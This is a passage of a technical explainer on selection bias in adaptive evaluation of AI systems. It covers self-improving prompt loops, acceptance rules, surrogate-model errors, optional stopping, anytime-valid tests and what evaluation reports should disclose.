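SIREN's intervals are valid for large samples if the shortlist is fixed before the evaluation and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Given one completed search, they describe how much the result would vary with other evaluation questions, but not how much it would vary if the tuner ran again and found other prompts, so they are not intervals for θ(B). If a developer sees the result, writes new prompts and evaluates them on the same questions, the guarantee no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues leave such open-ended searches to future work.

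### Self-improvement loops

Some AI systems repeat this selection many times to improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang, researchers at Meta and Microsoft, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current version.

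For a fresh selection set, the average amount by which the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain is

(1 − h) σ κ, with σ² = s² + e² and h = s² / σ².

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise specific to each candidate, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates. On a reused set, the formula requires an extra term because the error that all the candidates share no longer averages to zero.

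Suppose s is 3 points and e is 5.6 points, a plausible value for 16 questions. The best candidate then scores 6.5 points above the average candidate but is only 1.5 points better, so its score overstates the gain by 5 points. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, the loop records a gain of 1.5 points and accepts a change that actually lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

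Harmful rewrites were common. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. A version of the formula that also accounts for the acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for changes accepted in the first generation with 16 questions. The observed average was 9.1, though predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

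#### Acceptance rules

Hu and Tang's main experiment, which they registered in advance, covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each version of the loop. They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With the ordinary "greedy" rule and 16 selection questions, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 selection questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

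They also tested stricter rules for accepting a change:

| Rule | When it accepts the best candidate | Held-out gain compared with greedy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It scores higher than the current version | 0 |
| McNemar test | It is significantly better at the 5% level | −7.4 and −12.3 for two models on question classification |
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on one half of the questions and beats the current version on the other | −1.6 ± 1.2 |
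| Bayes gate | Its estimated gain is positive after shrinkage based on a pilot run, and so is its measured gain | −2.1 ± 1.1 |

The last two figures are averages over all four settings with 16 questions, plus or minus one standard error. Neither difference is statistically significant, but there is no sign that stricter rules help over a whole run. This may be because a greedy loop becomes stricter by itself. Once a version gets a lucky score on the selection set, later candidates have to beat that inflated score on the same questions.

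Established prompt optimisers had the same bias. With 16 validation questions, GEPA, which evolves prompts, showed an average gain of 18.8 points on a banking task, but the real gain was 1.2. MIPROv2, which chooses among prompts by Bayesian optimisation, returned prompts 1.6 points worse than the starting one on that task, although its validation scores implied a 5-point gain. The inflated gains come from the validation scores that guide the search, whereas GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets.

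Hu and Tang corrected the reported gains without changing the loop by scoring the starting and final instructions on an audit set of 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

### When the surrogate itself is wrong

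Shrinkage works if the surrogate's assumptions are right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, February 2026) showed that fitting a model does not by itself remove the winner's curse, because optimisation favours regions where the model's predictions are too high.

In their simplest example, the outcome rises in a straight line as a setting t goes from 0 to t₀, then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data. If t₀ = 0.99 and the highest outcome is 1, the line accounts for about 96% of the variation. The optimiser picks t = 1, where the line predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Fitting a second model to separate data would give the same line, so it would not reveal the problem.

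The curse can also arise when the model is flexible enough to describe the truth. In another example, nearly all the data come from one of two locations, so the model can't distinguish a personal trait that matters everywhere from one that matters only at that location. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect between the two explanations. The optimiser then assigns some people to the rarely used location for a benefit that doesn't exist. Fitting the model to independent samples produces almost the same mistake, so splitting the data fails here too.

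Bastani and colleagues also simulated placing refugees in 43 locations, setting job prospects so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. Methods that relied on fitted models still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 surveyed papers in *Management Science* that optimised decisions with fitted models, 53 also used such models to estimate the benefit.

A surrogate-guided search for failures has the same structure as these experiments, though none of them involved AI evaluation. The search tests inputs where the surrogate predicts a high failure rate, and some of those predictions will be high because the surrogate is wrong. Accurate predictions on ordinary inputs are weak evidence that the predictions for the few inputs at the top of the ranking are accurate. However, an AI evaluator can usually check a prediction by running the selected input, whereas a refugee agency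 cannot observe how the same person would have fared elsewhere.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also produce a misleading score from a single input by choosing when to stop. If an input fails 20% of the time and the evaluator runs it until the first failure, dividing failures by runs gives an estimated failure rate of 40% on average.

Repeated significance tests have a similar problem. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level after every 100 questions, the chance of at least one significant result in 1,000 questions is about 19%. With no limit on the number of questions, a significant result will eventually appear. BayesAME's stopping rule is less risky because it ends testing when the interval is narrow rather than when the score is favourable, but it relies on the method's prior.

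An anytime-valid test allows the evaluator to check the result after every question. PACE, a published test that Hu and Tang included in their comparison, works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version at each question that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake grows by half if the new version is right and halves if the old one is. If the versions are equally good, the expected stake stays at 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality shows that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Accepting the new version only if the stake reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

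When each bet risks half the stake, the stake grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of these questions. A version that wins 60% is clearly better, but the test would usually miss it, even with unlimited questions. A test with smaller bets could detect such an improvement, though more slowly.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. After each question, the interval consists of every value that an anytime-valid test has not yet rejected. This guarantee makes the intervals wider than ordinary ones. One common version is about 1.5 times as wide at the sample size it is tuned for, so a margin of 4 points becomes about 6.

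These guarantees apply to one fixed candidate tested on fresh questions. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing questions across generations, voids the guarantees. If the candidates are fixed in advance, a stricter threshold can account for how many there are, as in leaderboard comparisons.

### When confirming each failure is enough

A developer who only wants to find and repair failures has little need for an unbiased failure rate. In the example of 100 inputs, the selected input fails, and only its rate is exaggerated. The developer still needs to know that the failure is genuine and can happen again. If an input fails 20% of the time, ten new runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one more failure.

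Fresh runs do not remove false discoveries caused by a grader's consistent errors, so a person or an independent grader should check each failure that the developer plans to report or act on.

Failure rates also matter when the developer tests a repair. Suppose the worst input failed 55% of the time during the search and fails 20% of the time after the repair. The rate would have fallen by the same amount if the developer had changed nothing, so the drop isn't evidence that the repair worked. To measure the effect, the developer has to make fresh runs of both the old and the new version. Rates also matter for deciding which failures to repair first, since the highest observed rates are partly due to chance.

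### What to disclose

A reader can't correct for selection without knowing how it happened. A report of an adaptive evaluation should state:

- whether the main figure describes one selected input or prompt, the procedure that found it, or average performance
- how many candidates the search tried, including discarded ones, and how many runs each received
- which questions guided the search, how often it reused them, and whether any contributed to the final score
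- when the search was meant to stop, and whether the evaluator decided this in advance
- the score used for selection and a score from fresh data, with the standard error of the fresh score
- how the surrogate was fitted, and how well it predicted randomly chosen inputs that it had not seen
- who or what graded the results, and how many of the reported failures an independent check confirmed

For the example of 100 inputs, this summary might be enough: "We ran 100 inputs ten times each, as planned. The highest failure rate was 60%. In 100 fresh runs, that input failed 22 times (95% interval 15% to 31%), and two people confirmed every failure." A reader who saw only the 60% would think the input fails nearly three times as often as it did in the fresh runs.
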